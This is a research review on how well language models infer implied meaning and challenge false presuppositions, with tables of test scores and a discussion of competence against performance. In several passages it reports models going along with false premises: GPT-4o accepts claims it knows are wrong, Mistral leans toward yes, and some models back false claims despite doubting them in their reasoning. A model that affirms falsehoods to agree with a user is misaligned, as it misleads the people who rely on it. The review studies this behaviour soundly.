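Cao and colleagues also used longer dialogues from an American and a Chinese television comedy. Gemini beat the average of ten native speakers on five of the six tests. One of those five used English dialogues in which a speaker openly breaks one of Grice's maxims, as in Grice's example of the reference letter. The samples are small, and Gemini may already have seen the scripts. However, the researchers replaced the characters' names and wrote the answer options for the tests of irony and broken maxims.

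People outperformed models on two other tests from 2026. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, asked models whether an implied claim was true, using both invented dialogues and real telephone conversations. Arai and Ren (2026), in *DRInQ*, varied the context of a fixed question and asked models to choose among five possible meanings. For example, "Have you done your homework?" is a scolding when a father says it to a daughter who is gaming, but a confession when a panicked student says it to classmates.

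| Test | Items | Best model | Score | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no exchanges, English | 718 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.86 (on 600 of them) |
| Broken maxims in TV dialogue, English | 20 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Invented dialogues | 144 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Real telephone conversations | 50 | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Questions in varied contexts, hard items | 400 | o3 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

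The result on telephone conversations looks like the best evidence of a deficit, but it is hard to interpret because people and models had to meet different standards. Every model except Llama 3.3 70B did worse than random guessing, where a model passed if it considered the implied claim more likely true than false. People rated each claim from 1 to 7 and passed if the rating was above their own average for all their items. In half of those items the speaker had gone on to cancel the implicature, which probably lowered the average, so people could pass on a claim they thought rather unlikely. In one item, the speaker said "We're close to the golf course" and the implied claim was that the family golfs near home, which a cautious reader might well doubt.

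A second measure, which treats people and models more equally, is whether belief in the claim drops after the speaker cancels it. The best model passed 84 percent of the telephone items and people passed 92 percent, a gap of four items out of 50.

High scores on this test are also hard to interpret. Two models correctly judged every implicature from "some" to "not all" without seeing what the speaker had said.

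The gap on questions in varied contexts is partly due to how Arai and Ren chose the items. They selected the 400 hard items partly because models and annotators disagreed on them, which lowers the models' scores. They also kept only items on which at least four of five annotators agreed, so those annotators could not average less than 0.80. GPT-4o scored 0.82 on the full set of 819 items, though it had written them itself. Still, some errors look real. When an older sibling asks "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?", people see an offer of help, while one of the models chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself."

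So prompted models can infer implicatures, at least in short exchanges, though this may still be hard for them in natural conversation. Model size also matters. In *Implicature in Interaction* (2025), GPT-4o's interpretations of ordinary implicatures were close to people's, and smaller models' interpretations were less close. The low scores for explaining implied content in Italian speeches came from GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model than GPT-4o.

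None of these studies gave the same models everyday and political implicatures in the same format, so it is unknown how much politics adds to the difficulty. A tester could make this comparison by writing four explanations for each remark, political or everyday, and supplying the facts needed to interpret it.

### Knowing a fact and challenging the speaker

To handle a false presupposition, the reader has to notice what the speaker takes for granted and then object to it. Two related studies from 2025 tested whether GPT-4o and two small open models do this in German. Both studies asked every question three times and had seven annotators judge whether each reply rejected the false claim, accepted it or was unclear.

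In *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) wrote questions about invented events at party conferences. One question asked whether the far-right AfD resented its co-leader Tino Chrupalla's language course at the conference of the centre-right CDU. There was no such course. The 1,104 questions combined 23 presupposition triggers with different sentence forms, pairs of parties, and likely or unlikely activities.

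Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, used positions that four parties submitted to Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting advice tool. For each position, the model answered two direct questions, such as whether the AfD favours permanent border controls (it does) and whether it opposes them. It also answered loaded questions, such as whether voters resented the AfD's opposition to border controls. The direct questions test whether the model can identify the party's position, and the loaded ones test whether it uses that information to correct a speaker who has the position wrong.

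| Model | False events rejected | Direct questions answered correctly | False positions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84% | 77% | 38% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16% | 51% | 21% |
| Mistral 7B | 2% | 62% | 10% |

Llama scored 51 percent on the direct questions, about the same as random guessing, so it may fail to correct false positions simply because it lacks the relevant knowledge. Mistral answered 80 percent of the direct questions correctly when the answer was yes, but only 43 percent when it was no. A tendency to agree would explain much of that gap.

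GPT-4o is the most informative case because it often answered direct questions about the facts correctly. Even when it got all six right, it rejected the false claim all three times in only 53 percent of cases. In the rest, it accepted the claim or gave an unclear reply at least once. This is good evidence that stating a fact when asked and using it to contradict a speaker are separate abilities. Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that models imitate people's reluctance to contradict each other. They left out any instruction to check the premises so that they could see how the models behave in ordinary use.

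Plausibility probably explains much of the difference between GPT-4o's scores of 84 percent on events and 38 percent on positions. The model rejected 94 percent of the unlikely invented events, such as karaoke, but only 74 percent of the likely ones, such as speeches. It is easier to be wrong about a party's position on border controls than about whether a politician sang karaoke at a rival's conference.

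*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested models including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro on claims about health, science and general knowledge. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 points, and the models still failed to challenge 26 to 42 percent of the false claims. The failure rate rose to between 37 and 70 percent when the user demanded a text with evidence for the claim. In some of those cases the models may have been following instructions, since the user had asked for one side of the argument. The researchers also read 240 of the failures by two open models, and in 57 percent of them the model expressed doubt in its written reasoning before supporting the claim.

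*Polistemics* (2026) tested three recent models on party positions in the 2025 German and Dutch elections, using controlled and imperfect evidence. The failures were concentrated in cases where that evidence was inconclusive.

### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish *competence*, what someone is able to do, from *performance*, what they do on a given occasion. For example, a tired reader who misunderstands a sentence has not lost the ability to read. A test score measures performance, so to draw conclusions about competence, a tester has to change the conditions and see whether the failure persists.

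*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested Minerva-7B, a small open model, with falsehoods about 25 facts, each worded in five ways. The model made 18 errors when the question presupposed the falsehood, and between one and four with each of the other wordings. The facts were the same each time, so ignorance of them can't explain the difference.

The wording of the request can matter just as much. Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, collected science questions with a fatal flaw, such as one where a player holds 561 club cards from a deck of 543. Four older models pointed out the flaw 10 to 35 percent of the time when asked only to answer the question, and 75 to 95 percent of the time when asked whether it had a problem. But every test question was flawed, so a model that always said "yes" to the second request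 would have scored 100 percent.

Models look less capable when a test also includes sound questions. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used 500 sound questions and 500 with a false presupposition. When asked outright whether the premise was sound, Qwen2.5-7B gave the sound questions an average score of 0.93 and the faulty ones 0.84. The model could hardly tell them apart, so at least some failures reflect a real lack of knowledge or ability.

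Models can also judge whether a claim is true when the question is about something else. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave ten open models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The answer is always yes, even if X is false, but the models often answered as if the question were whether X is true. Depending on the phrase used in place of "I believe", accuracy on true claims ranged from 50 points higher than on false claims ("I vaguely remember") to 14 points lower ("I seriously doubt").

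Telling the models not to fact-check raised their accuracy on false claims from 48 to 81 percent for "believe" and three similar expressions. Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models had the ability but misunderstood the task. This is plausible, but accuracy would also have risen if the instruction had only made the models more willing to say "yes." Models may have misjudged what the user wanted to know both here, where they checked a claim they should only have reported, and in the loaded questions about German parties, where they left a false claim unchecked.

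Small models seem to depend most on how the prompt is worded. In the test with varied contexts, better prompts raised GPT-5-nano's score from 41 to 73 percent on the full set and GPT-5-mini's from 71 to 81, but hardly changed larger models' scores. A low score from a small model under a single prompt is therefore weak evidence of what prompted models can do.

The distinction can also become an excuse if a tester keeps rewriting the prompt until the model passes, because then no failure counts against the model. A prompt can give away part of the answer, too. Asking whether a speech contains a false presupposition points the model to something that needs checking, but an analyst with hundreds of unread speeches needs the model to detect this without the hint.

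A reasonable prompt defines the task and the labels but doesn't hint at whether a particular passage implies anything. Testers should write several versions of the prompt and report every result. If a large current model still fails on passages where people given the same text and instructions agree, poor reasoning becomes the most likely explanation.

### The case for a lasting limit

The strongest argument for a lasting limit is that the text often does not contain the answer. For each text x, the best a reader can do is choose the label k that is most probable given that text. The highest possible accuracy is therefore

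average over all x of max_k P(k | x)

Suppose 60 percent of the politicians who post "thoughts and prayers" are sincere and 40 percent are sarcastic. A reader who sees only those words can't be right more than 60 percent of the time, however well they reason.

Supplying the context helps only if someone knows which context matters. That context may be a remark from the previous day, a tone of voice missing from the transcript, or a memory shared by the people in the room. New allusions will also appear after a model's training data ends.

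Disagreement between readers also limits how well a model can score. Arai and Ren required four out of five annotators to agree on an item, and only 81 percent of the items they checked met that standard, even though the items were short scenes written to have one clear meaning. Political remarks probably divide readers more, as they divided the voters in Gotzner's study, and a model that agrees with one side will be wrong according to the other.

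### The case against a lasting limit

These limits apply to people as well. Some questions can't be answered from the text alone, so a low score on them isn't evidence that a model reasons worse than a person given the same text. Testers can supply the speaker, the date and the events, and a model can take in far more background than a human annotator would read. Where readers disagree, the model could estimate how many of them, or which groups, would draw each inference, and testers could compare that estimate with survey results instead of a single gold label.

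Rising scores on the same collection of everyday exchanges are also evidence against a fixed limit. GPT-3 scored 58 percent, GPT-4 scored 82 percent, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 86 percent with little or no extended reasoning. In politics, prompted models took the top places in the competition on evasive answers. GPT-5.2 scored lower there, probably in large part because of its prompt.

Most of the low scores on political text come from older or smaller models, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both available by July 2026, appear to be the newest models with published results on implied meaning, but those results are for everyday and fictional dialogue.

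The case against a lasting limit on models' reasoning is stronger for short passages supplied with the necessary background, where the best model already matches people, than for natural conversation or false claims that a speaker presupposes. GPT-4o's failure to use facts it had is the hardest result to explain by missing context or disputed labels. Repeating that test on a current model, with and without an instruction to check the premises, would show whether the problem persists.
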